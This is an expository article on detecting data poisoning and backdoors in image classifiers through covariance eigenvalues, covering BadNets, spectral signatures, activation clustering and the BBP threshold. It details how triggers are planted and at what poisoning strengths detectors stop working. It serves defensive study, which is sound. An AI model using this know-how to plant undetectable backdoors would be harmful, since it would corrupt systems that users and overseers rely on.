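# Spiked-covariance theory and the spectral detection of poisoned data and backdoors

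## Poisoned training data and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training examples. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, or trojan, which is a behaviour that the trained model shows only when its input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Spectral detectors try to find the poisoned examples through the variance they add to the model's internal activations. Judging whether a given amount of variance is suspicious requires knowing how much would occur by chance. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, addresses this question, especially through its spiked-covariance models, which describe data made of noise plus a few directions of extra variance.

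### How a few images plant a backdoor

The attack on neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary signs, so a user who tested it on held-out pictures, none of which had the note, would have noticed nothing.

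In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one attack, they took photographs of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, so that it could pass for a bit of cloud, and added the photographs to the training set with the label "bird". Networks trained on the poisoned data still classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a network trained on clean data, but they tended to classify planes with the grey pixel as birds. The attack success rate is the share of marked test images that receive the attacker's label, and Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed when this rate reached roughly 90%. For the plane attack, 250 poisoned images were too few and 500 were enough, while several other pairs of classes needed only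 250.

Five hundred images make up about 1% of the enlarged training set and about 9% of the images labelled "bird". Papers use "poisoning rate" for both figures. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines it over the whole training set. A detector that examines one class at a time depends on the poisoned share of that class, so ε always means the class share here, which is 500/5,500, or about 0.09, in the example.

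The plane attack is a dirty-label attack because it gives the poisoned images a false label. A clean-label attack adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so checking the labels doesn't reveal it. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks, and that over 73% of the evaluations used CIFAR-10 or the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The plane attack is therefore typical of the research, but probably easier to defend against than one by a careful attacker.

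### Why defenders examine representations, one class at a time

When Tran and colleagues ran their detector directly on the images, the signal was too weak to find. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attack's grey pixel changes three of them, while ordinary photographs of birds differ from one another in background, pose and lighting over most of the frame. The signal was still too weak when they turned off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that would otherwise have moved the pixel around.

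Their detector did work on representations. A representation is the vector of activations (the outputs of individual units) that a trained network computes for an input at a chosen layer. The usual explanation for the difference is that the trigger predicts the label by itself, so training favours weights that amplify it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain that a network labels a real bird "bird" because of its bird features, but labels a marked plane "bird" because of its plane features together with the mark, so the activations differ even though the label is the same. In their experiments on MNIST, detection improved when they used the last hidden layer alone. Early layers respond to low-level features such as edges, which have little to do with why the network chose a label.

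*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean representations mixed together, and gives a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example. But Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisoned images in experiments whose triggers included single pixels, so the outcome must depend on more than trigger size.

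The procedure examines each class separately because the false label puts the poisoned planes among the birds. That class then contains a large clean population and a small poisoned one, and the difference between them may be the largest source of variation. This is much less likely over the whole training set, because training pushes the ten classes apart and the differences between them would be much larger. The poisoned share would also fall from 9% to 1%. Some variety within a class does no harm. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, poisoned it with marked cars, and still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Since the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, the procedure has to check all of them.

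### The sample covariance and its eigenvalues

Take the n examples that carry one label, and let x₁, …, xₙ be their representations, each a vector of p numbers, with average x̄. The sample covariance matrix is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ,

a p × p table whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction, meaning any vector v of length 1, the number vᵀSv is the variance of the examples along v. An eigenvector of S is a direction that satisfies Sv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is then exactly the variance along it.

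Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901, orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The matrix S is an estimate of the population covariance Σ, which one would obtain from an unlimited supply of examples.

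If the poisoned examples lie to one side of the clean ones, they increase the variance along the line between the two groups. Tran and colleagues measured this with the largest singular value of the representations, which grows with the spread along the top eigenvector. It rose from 1,194 for birds alone to 1,613 with marked planes added, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. For cats, adding marked cars raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884. Their detector ranks the examples by distance from the mean along the top eigenvector and discards the most extreme.

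A real defender sees only the poisoned top value of 1,613, not the clean value of 1,194. The defender therefore needs another standard for how large the top value of an unpoisoned class should be, and the naive standard is badly wrong.

### How noise alone spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose that clean representations were pure noise, with the same variance σ² in every direction. All p eigenvalues of Σ would then equal σ², but those of S could still be far from σ². Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, gives an example with ten observations of ten independent Gaussian variables, all with variance 1. Every population eigenvalue is 1, but in a typical sample the eigenvalues range from 0.003 to 3.07. Someone who saw only the sample would wrongly conclude that the data had a strong preferred direction.

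The cause is selection. Fix a direction before looking at the data, and 5,000 Gaussian examples will estimate the variance along it with a standard error of about 2%. PCA does not fix the direction beforehand. It searches all directions in p-dimensional space and returns the one in which this particular sample happens to vary most, and the more dimensions there are to search, the more extreme the winner. (A defender who already knew where the poisoned group lay could check that single direction and would notice an excess variance of 10% easily. Most of the difficulty of spectral detection comes from having to search.)

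Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 how wide the spread is. Let the coordinates of the data be independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and let n and p both grow while the ratio p/n approaches a constant γ. The histogram of the eigenvalues of S then settles on a fixed curve,

f(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πγσ²λ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)².

The interval from λ₋ to λ₊ is called the bulk, and its upper end λ₊ is called the edge. Both endpoints depend only on the scale σ² and the ratio γ, and the noise need not be Gaussian.

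Convergence of the histogram is not enough for a detector, because one eigenvalue among 4,096 makes up only 0.02% of the histogram and could lie far above λ₊ without changing the limiting curve. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (Bhattacharyya, Chattopadhyay and Basu, 2024) states a second theorem that covers the largest eigenvalue. If the entries also have a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to λ₊. In a finite sample, it falls slightly above or below λ₊.

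The size of γ depends on which representation the defender takes from the network. In a residual network of the kind common for CIFAR-10, the last group of layers has 64 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid of activations. Averaging each grid gives a representation with p = 64, and keeping every position gives p = 4,096. For a class of 5,000 images, averaging gives γ = 0.0128 and √γ ≈ 0.113, so the edges are (1 − 0.113)² ≈ 0.79 and (1 + 0.113)² ≈ 1.24 in units of σ². Keeping every position gives γ = 0.8192 and √γ ≈ 0.905, so the edges are about 0.01 and 3.63. The table compares these values of γ with two ratios that Johnstone uses as illustrations.

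| Dimension p and sample size n | γ | Lower edge (σ² = 1) | Upper edge (σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 64, n = 5,000 | 0.0128 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| p = n/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| p = 4,096, n = 5,000 | 0.8192 | 0.01 | 3.63 |
| p = n | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A top eigenvalue of 2 would be overwhelming evidence of structure in the averaged representation, but it would lie well inside the bulk in the full representation. Both cases use the same images and network and differ only in the number of coordinates per image.

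Small classes make things worse. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, γ is about 8.2 and the edge rises to 14.9. Because 500 points span at most 500 directions, about 88% of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the rest account for all of the variance.

Real activations are not independent noise of equal variance, so the theory must be applied with care. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the coordinates of a single data point are unlikely to be independent. Later theorems cover data with a general covariance Σ, but the bulk is then more complicated. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) applies the law to neural network activations and treats it as a calibrated reference point, since deep networks rarely behave like pure noise. *Data Field Theory* (Finotello, Lahoche and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical spectrum of real data as a near-continuous bulk with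 some isolated spikes above it, and stresses that the cut between signal and noise depends on the assumed noise model. For a defender, a spike is therefore evidence only of structure. A clean class of bird photographs, some showing birds in flight and others birds on water, could produce one without an attack.

Spectral detection therefore depends on whether a small poisoned group produces an eigenvalue that noise would not. This must depend on the group's size, its distance from the clean examples, the noise level and γ. When the noise is equal in every direction, there is a sharp cut-off called the BBP threshold (after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché). If the group is too weak to reach it, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge, where noise alone would have put it.

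### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean determining whether a class contains poisoned examples, which of its examples are poisoned, or whether a trained model has a backdoor. Methods that can do one of these often cannot do another.

Chen and colleagues split the representations of each class into two clusters. In poisoned classes, the poisoned examples landed in a cluster of their own more than 99% of the time. But the clustering algorithm, k-means, also returns two clusters for a clean class, so they needed a further test to tell whether either cluster was poison. One option was to compare the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split according to the share of poisoned examples. Another was the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data; they suggested a cut-off between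 0.10 and 0.15. The option that took the most computation was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see whether the new network gave the removed examples their stated label or that of another class. The detector of Tran and colleagues doesn't test whether a class is poisoned. It removes a fixed quota of high-scoring examples from every class, which means losing some good data.

The top eigenvalue of a class's covariance matrix can help show whether the class contains poisoned examples, and the top eigenvector can help identify them. Even when the eigenvalue is well separated from the bulk, the eigenvector may be too poorly aligned with the poisoned group to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones well.

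Checking a trained model for a backdoor is a different problem, because the defender may have no training data to examine. *DeBackdoor* (2025) considers a developer who receives a model from an untrusted supplier, can only query it, and has a few clean samples for validation. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no samples and queries only the network's final layer to decide whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is poisoned. "Poisoned" here means that the trigger sends inputs to that class, and need not refer to any training examples. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed operate after training, so this is the more common setting in the literature.

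A test of the training data and a test of the model can also disagree when both are correct. An attacker can create a backdoor by editing a network's weights directly, without poisoning any examples, so the covariance of the training data holds no trace of the attack. Conversely, in the case of the 250 marked planes, the bird class contained poison, but the network trained on it did not meet Tran and colleagues' own standard for having a backdoor.

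## The variance a poisoned group adds, and the detector built on it

If a class contains a clean group and a poisoned group, its covariance depends on the spread within each group and the gap between their means. Spectral detectors use this gap, and a short calculation gives the exact variance it adds.

### The covariance of a mixture

Let the clean representations have mean μ_clean and covariance Σ_clean, and the poisoned ones μ_poison and Σ_poison. Write Δ = μ_poison − μ_clean. With a poisoned share of ε, the mean of the whole class is μ = μ_clean + εΔ, which lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned one. A clean example x therefore deviates from the class mean by

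x − μ = (x − μ_clean) − εΔ,

and a poisoned example by (x − μ_poison) + (1 − ε)Δ.

The covariance is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. Within each group the cross terms average to zero, because the examples deviate from their own group's mean by zero on average. The clean group then contributes Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and the poisoned group contributes Σ_poison + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weight these by 1 − ε and ε, note that (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), and the result is

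Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The derivation does not require Gaussian data. The identity also holds exactly for a finite sample if every mean, covariance and share is computed from that sample.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ has rank one, since it maps every vector to a multiple of Δ. Along a unit vector v, the gap adds variance ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩², where ⟨v, Δ⟩ is the inner product. This equals ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² when v points along Δ and zero when v is perpendicular to it. The change in the average activation vector defines a single direction, even though a trigger may change thousands of activations.

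Suppose both groups have variance σ² in every direction. Then p − 1 eigenvalues of Σ equal σ², and the other equals σ² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or σ²(1 + ℓ), where ℓ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² is the spike strength. Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves ℓ when ε is small, and halving the distance ‖Δ‖ between the groups cuts ℓ to a quarter.

### From a singular vector to a cleaned training set

Tran and colleagues' detector takes as input the labelled training set, an untrained network and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

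1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the n representations at a chosen layer and subtract their average.
3. Stack the centred representations as the rows of an n × p matrix M and find its top right singular vector v. Because MᵀM = nS, this is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance S.
4. Give each example the outlier score ⟨xᵢ − x̄, v⟩².
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the bound, which is 1.5εn if the bound is exact.
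6. When every label is done, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The score works because the class mean lies close to the clean group. Along v, the clean mean is ε|⟨v, Δ⟩| from the class mean, and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)|⟨v, Δ⟩| from it. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the second distance is ten times the first, so the squared distances differ by a factor of 100. If half the class were poisoned, the two distances would be equal and would no longer give either group higher scores.

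The procedure deletes more examples than the bound because some clean images may outscore poisoned ones, but this margin does not protect against a bound that is too low. A defender who assumes at most 250 poisoned images deletes 375 per class, so if the attacker planted 500, at least 125 remain even if the ranking is perfect. A higher bound removes more clean data. With a bound of 500, the procedure deletes 7,500 of the 50,500 images in a poisoned CIFAR-10, and at least 7,000 of them are clean. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call it impractical to assume a known poisoning rate and treat the percentage to delete as a setting to tune.

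### What the detector removed from CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. The triggers were single pixels, small X shapes or small L shapes. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class. Tran and colleagues call these amounts 5% and 10% because they divide by the class's 5,000 clean images. With the poisoned images included in the total, the shares are 4.8% and 9.1%. The table gives some of the results. Its last column is the share of marked test images that a network trained on clean data assigned to the attacker's label.

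| Marked images and false label | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
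| Ships as frogs | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Cats as horses | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

In the 16 runs that Tran and colleagues put in the main text, between 0 and 57 poisoned images remained after filtering, and attack success after retraining never exceeded 8.3%. That maximum came from a pair of classes that a clean network already confused 8.0% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92 and 93%, so losing clean data did no visible harm. Results were similar across all 36 runs with this architecture, and in 20 of them no poisoned images remained. A different architecture, VGG, also gave similar results.

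Removal worked even when it was incomplete. In the worst run, 57 marked planes remained among the birds, too few to restore the backdoor. Other pairs of classes may need more complete removal. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that 62 marked trucks among the deer gave an attack success rate of 33%.

Among the 36 runs, more than four poisoned images survived only in runs where the attack had succeeded less than 90% of the time before the removal. This fits the idea that a network that relies more on the trigger also separates the marked images more widely. But a backdoor can be harmful and still hard to find. When Hayase and colleagues reran the detector on marked truck images, it removed 471 of 500 but none of 125, even though those 125 gave the attack a 63% success rate.

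Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit because, on average, the method removed the most poison there. A real defender can't choose a layer this way without already knowing which images are poisoned. But many of the later layers also worked, so the choice probably matters less than it might have.

The identity helps explain why cruder methods failed. On raw pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing one pixel alters three numbers by at most 1 each, so the mark contributes at most 3 to ‖Δ‖² and, with ε = 1/11, at most 0.25 to the variance. If the overall brightness of the photographs varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1, it would add about 31 to the variance along a single direction. The average difference between planes and birds also increases ‖Δ‖², but evidently not enough for detection. Projecting the learned representations on a random direction also failed.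 In p dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/p of ‖Δ‖², which is a tiny fraction when p is in the thousands. The lengths of the representation vectors separated the groups slightly, with substantial overlap.

### Clean groups inside a class

The mixture identity applies to any two groups, whether or not one of them is poison. One reviewer, in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published with the paper, pointed out that a class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats, each with its own mean. An even split between two clean groups adds variance equal to a quarter of the squared distance between their means, about three times what a poisoned group making up one eleventh of the class adds at the same distance.

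The merged "pets" class tests this case. Tran and colleagues hid marked cars among the pets in some runs and labelled marked pets as automobiles in eight others, where between 0 and 6 of the poisoned images survived. Attack success fell to 0.3% or less in all 16 runs with the merged label. The likely reason is that training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to keep them far apart.

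The test is fairly easy, though, because two clean groups of equal size lie at the same distance from the class mean, so neither looks like a set of outliers. A small clean group, such as the 9% of bird photographs taken over water, would produce the same pattern of scores as poison. After the rebuttal, the reviewer was still concerned that Tran and colleagues had not tested benign outliers or classes with strongly separated groups, or considered how an attacker might try to evade the detector.

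### A gap large enough to guarantee separation

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method must work if the gap is large enough. In their lemma, σ² is an upper bound: neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. They call the groups ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t on the distance |⟨x − μ, v⟩| such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie below it. The vector v is again the top eigenvector, now of the population covariance Σ. The lemma states that for ε < 1/2, the groups are separable whenever

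‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

When both groups have variance exactly σ² in every direction, this is the same as ℓ ≥ 6(1 − ε).

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction σ²/s² of a group lies further than s from its mean along any direction. A cut-off more than σ/√ε from both group means therefore puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. It remains to show that the means are far enough apart along v.

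Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². By the mixture identity, the variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩². Putting the two bounds together gives

⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the lemma's condition, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖². So ⟨v, Δ⟩² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and hence at least 4σ²/ε. (Tran and colleagues state only 2σ²/ε, which is too weak for the last step, but their own algebra gives 4σ²/ε.)

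If the cut-off is t = |⟨v, Δ⟩|/2, its distance from each group mean is (1/2 − ε)|⟨v, Δ⟩|, which is close to half the gap when ε is small, and Chebyshev's inequality completes the argument. Tran and colleagues omit a factor of 1 − 2ε here. With it restored, the argument supports the constant 6 for ε up to about 0.05 but needs about 7.1 when ε = 1/11. They describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary, and the correction doesn't change how the required gap depends on σ² and ε when ε is small.

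The lemma also doesn't fully cover the deletion rule. Up to εn poisoned examples and nearly εn clean ones could lie above the cut-off, so removing everything above it could require almost 2εn deletions, but the algorithm makes only 1.5εn.

For finite samples, Tran and colleagues require ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε, ε < 1/4, a limit on how far any example may lie from its group's mean, and a sample size n of at least the order of p log(n)/ε. By a theorem on sample covariances, random fluctuation then raises the largest variance within each group by at most a quarter, so they can apply the original lemma to the sample, and its conclusion holds with probability at least 9/10. CIFAR-10 classes are much too small to meet the sample-size condition. With the 4,096-dimensional representations that Hayase and colleagues used, p log(n)/ε is about 390,000, before any constant factor, and the poisoned class has 5,500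 images.

### Checking the identity against the reported singular values

Tran and colleagues report enough statistics to test the identity on two attacks, one with planes labelled as birds and the other with cars labelled as cats. The poison moved the mean representation of the bird class by 6.194 and of the cat class by 7.343. The class mean moves by εΔ, so dividing these distances by ε gives ‖Δ‖.

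They do not give the number of poisoned images with these statistics, but they plot 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images for their example and say that these two attacks need the larger number of poisoned images. With ε = 500/5,500 = 1/11, the gaps are 68.1 and 80.8.

The reported singular values belong to the centred matrix M, so each one is √n times the square root of an eigenvalue of S. The gap alone should then produce a singular value of √(nε(1 − ε))·‖Δ‖, or about 21.3‖Δ‖.

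| | Birds and marked planes | Cats and marked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value, clean images only | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Prediction from the gap alone | 1,453 | 1,722 |
| Top singular value reported with poison | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| ‖Δ‖² | 4,642 | 6,524 |
| 6σ²/ε, required by the lemma | 18,825 | 13,650 |

The predictions are about 10% below the reported values, as expected, because the gap alone gives a minimum and the images within each group also vary along Δ. If the poisoned images vary no more than the clean ones in any direction, the identity also gives maximums of about 1,918 for the birds and 2,026 for the cats, and both reported values fall within these ranges. The same calculation rules out 250 poisoned images, because the minimums would then be 2,007 and 2,379, well above what Tran and colleagues measured.

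The lower singular values fit as well. The poison appears to have added one new value at the top and moved each old one down a place, with a small increase from the additional images. For the birds, the second and third values with poison are 1,207 and 1,130, while the first and second without it are 1,194 and 1,116. For the cats, the corresponding values are 1,031 and 914 with poison, and 1,017 and 892 without it. We would expect this pattern from a rank-one spike whose direction is largely unrelated to the main variation among clean images.

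But the lemma's condition fails for both attacks. The largest clean variance is 1,194²/5,000, or about 285, for the birds and 207 for the cats, and σ² can't be smaller than these. The squared gap is therefore about a quarter of what the lemma requires for the birds and about half for the cats. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the detector still removed nearly all the marked images. Across the runs, it left at most 7 of the 500 marked planes among the birds and at most one of the 500 marked cars among the cats.

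Part of the slack arises because σ² is set by the direction in which the images vary most, but only the variance along the line between the groups matters. For the birds, subtracting the gap's contribution from the reported top eigenvalue shows that the average variance within the groups along Δ is at most 90. The corresponding standard deviation is about 9.5, so the group means are more than seven standard deviations apart. Chebyshev's inequality is also very cautious because it allows for any distribution. A cut-off halfway between the means would be about 3.6 standard deviations from the clean mean. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 8% of the clean images to lie at least that far from their mean, compared with about 0.03% for a Gaussian distribution.

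## When the poisoned direction becomes visible

Tran and colleagues' lemma gives a gap between clean and poisoned examples that is large enough for spectral detection, but it doesn't establish which gaps are too small. When clean variance is the same in every direction, the BBP threshold is the smallest gap that a defender can detect from the top eigenvalue of a large sample's covariance matrix.

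### The transition at √γ

Suppose again that both groups have variance σ² in every direction. Let n and p grow while p/n approaches γ and ℓ stays fixed. The top eigenvalue of the sample covariance S then settles at

σ²(1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ,

σ²(1 + √γ)² if ℓ ≤ √γ.

The second value is the edge of the bulk, and the dividing point ℓ = √γ is the BBP threshold.

For example, suppose a class has 5,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, and representations with 4,096 dimensions. The edge is at 3.63σ² and the threshold is at ℓ = 0.905. If the group means are 9σ apart, ℓ is 0.80 and the top eigenvalue stays at 3.63σ². If they are 12σ apart, ℓ is 1.43 and the top eigenvalue rises to 3.82σ².

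In the second case, the poisoned direction can be detected even though the true variance along Δ is only 2.43σ², well below the edge. The top eigenvector can lean towards Δ without pointing exactly along it, so it also picks up chance variation in the sample. The variance from both sources together can exceed the most that noise alone produces in any direction. The top sample eigenvalue therefore overstates the true variance along Δ.

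The outlier lies σ²(ℓ − √γ)²/ℓ above the edge. Because ℓ − √γ is squared, the eigenvalue leaves the bulk very gradually as the spike grows. In this example, a spike 10% above the threshold puts the eigenvalue only about 0.008σ² above the edge.

### From Gaussian noise to two groups of images

Johnstone proposed the spiked model because real data often produce a few eigenvalues well separated from the rest. One of his examples was 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each measured at 256 points. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, then found the threshold for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables.

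They also showed that the top eigenvalue's fluctuations shrink as n^(−1/2) above the threshold and faster, as n^(−2/3), at or below it. For the class of 5,000 images, their scaling gives fluctuations of about 0.008σ² at the edge, so a spike 10% above the threshold lifts the top eigenvalue past the edge by roughly one fluctuation. With 64 dimensions instead of 4,096, the spike has to be about 30% above the threshold to lift it that far. In a finite sample, the top eigenvalue therefore separates from the edge gradually as the spike grows past √γ.

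Baik and colleagues found that below the threshold, the top eigenvalue's fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom law, as they do for pure noise. The top eigenvalue therefore has the same limit and the same limiting distribution of fluctuations in a weakly poisoned class as in a clean one, so in a large sample no test that uses only this eigenvalue can do better than guessing.

Neural-network activations are real numbers and not Gaussian. Baik and colleagues conjectured that real data would have the same threshold, and Baik and Silverstein proved it in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004). Their theorem covers real or complex data built from independent, identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment, and it allows any γ, including classes with fewer examples than dimensions. Féral and Péché later showed, in *The largest eigenvalues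 of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, that the Tracy–Widom law below the threshold also holds for non-Gaussian data if the entries have symmetric distributions with light tails.

The limits are fairly accurate even at modest sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated data with γ = 0.5 and spikes of strength 2 and 3, for which the theory predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. One Gaussian sample with 100 dimensions gave 3.55 and 4.66. A sample with 1,000 dimensions, in which every noise entry was −1 or 1, gave 3.76 and 4.67.

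A poisoned class still doesn't quite fit these theorems, which start from independent noise and stretch it along the spiked direction. An image's position along Δ is instead one of two values, depending on its group, plus noise. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) covers this case because it treats a fixed low-rank signal added to a noise matrix.

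As in the mixture calculation, each poisoned row of the centred data matrix is (1 − ε)Δ plus noise, and each clean row is −εΔ plus noise. The squares of these coefficients add up to nε(1 − ε). Dividing the matrix by σ√n therefore gives

N + θuvᵀ, with θ² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² = ℓ.

Here N is noise whose entries have variance 1/n, u is a unit vector that records which examples are poisoned, and v is the unit vector along Δ. (Centring also removes one of the noise's n dimensions, which makes no difference when n is large.) Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi obtain the threshold θ > γ^(1/4), or equivalently ℓ > √γ, and the same outlier position as before. For Gaussian noise their result holds for any u and v, so an attacker can't escape it by choosing which images to poison or which way the trigger moves them. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) confirm in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number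 of Outliers* that the two kinds of model have identical bulks and outliers when the noise entries are independent and identically distributed.

### Why a weak spike leaves no outlier

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from the details of their computations and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's argument makes the value easier to understand.

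Let z be a singular value of N + θuvᵀ that lies above all those of N, and let r and w be the unit singular vectors that go with it. By definition,

(N + θuvᵀ)w = zr and (N + θuvᵀ)ᵀr = zw.

Eliminating w from the two equations gives

(z² − NNᵀ)r = zθ⟨v, w⟩u + θ⟨u, r⟩Nv.

Now multiply by the inverse of z² − NNᵀ and take the inner product with u. The noise has no preferred direction, so two simplifications hold when n and p are large. The inner product of u with (z² − NNᵀ)⁻¹u approaches the average of 1/(z² − λ) over the n eigenvalues λ of NNᵀ, and the term that contains Nv tends to zero. What remains is

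⟨u, r⟩ ≈ θ⟨v, w⟩A(z),

where A(z) is the average of z/(z² − λ) over those n eigenvalues. Eliminating r instead of w gives ⟨v, w⟩ ≈ θ⟨u, r⟩B(z), where B(z) is the same average over the p eigenvalues of NᵀN. Both relations can hold with nonzero inner products only if

A(z)B(z) = 1/θ² = 1/ℓ.

The matrices NNᵀ and NᵀN have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With the Marchenko–Pastur law for those eigenvalues, the product on the left simplifies, and the condition on the outlier x = z² (in units of σ²) becomes

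(1/p) Σᵢ λᵢ/(x − λᵢ) = 1/ℓ,

where λ₁, …, λₚ are the eigenvalues of the noise covariance NᵀN.

When x is very large, the left side is close to zero. It increases as x comes down towards the bulk, approaching 1/√γ at the edge. It stays finite even though the denominators for the largest eigenvalues shrink to zero there, because the bulk has very few eigenvalues near its edge, where the Marchenko–Pastur density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge. If ℓ is above √γ, then 1/ℓ is below this limit and the equation has exactly one solution beyond the bulk, at (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ). If ℓ is below √γ, there is no solution, so no eigenvalue can leave the bulk.

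Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on how the noise eigenvalues thin out at the edge of the spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the example of a random rotation matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. They don't thin out gradually, so any added signal, however weak, produces an outlier.

### The threshold as a distance between the groups

Substituting the definition of ℓ gives the condition for a visible poisoned direction:

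‖Δ‖²/σ² > √γ / (ε(1 − ε)).

For the averaged representation, with p = 64 and n = 5,000, √γ is 0.113. If 5% of the class is poisoned, ε(1 − ε) is 0.0475, so ‖Δ‖²/σ² must exceed 2.38, which means the clean and poisoned means must be at least about 1.5σ apart. Tran and colleagues' lemma requires ‖Δ‖²/σ² ≥ 6/ε = 120, or a distance of about 11σ. With p = 4,096 and 1% poisoned, √γ is 0.905 and ε(1 − ε) is 0.0099, so the means must be about 9.6σ apart by the first calculation.

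| Dimension p | Class size n | Poisoned examples | BBP threshold for ‖Δ‖ | ‖Δ‖ required by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 1.5σ | 11.0σ |
| 64 | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 3.4σ | 24.5σ |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 4.4σ | 11.0σ |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 9.6σ | 24.5σ |
| 4,096 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 7.8σ | 11.0σ |

The last two columns differ partly because they describe different outcomes. The lemma guarantees that scores along the top eigenvector separate most poisoned examples from most clean ones, while the BBP threshold only marks where the top eigenvalue begins to respond. At 1.5σ the two groups overlap heavily. With Gaussian noise, even a defender who knew Δ exactly and cut halfway between the means would misclassify about 22% of each group.

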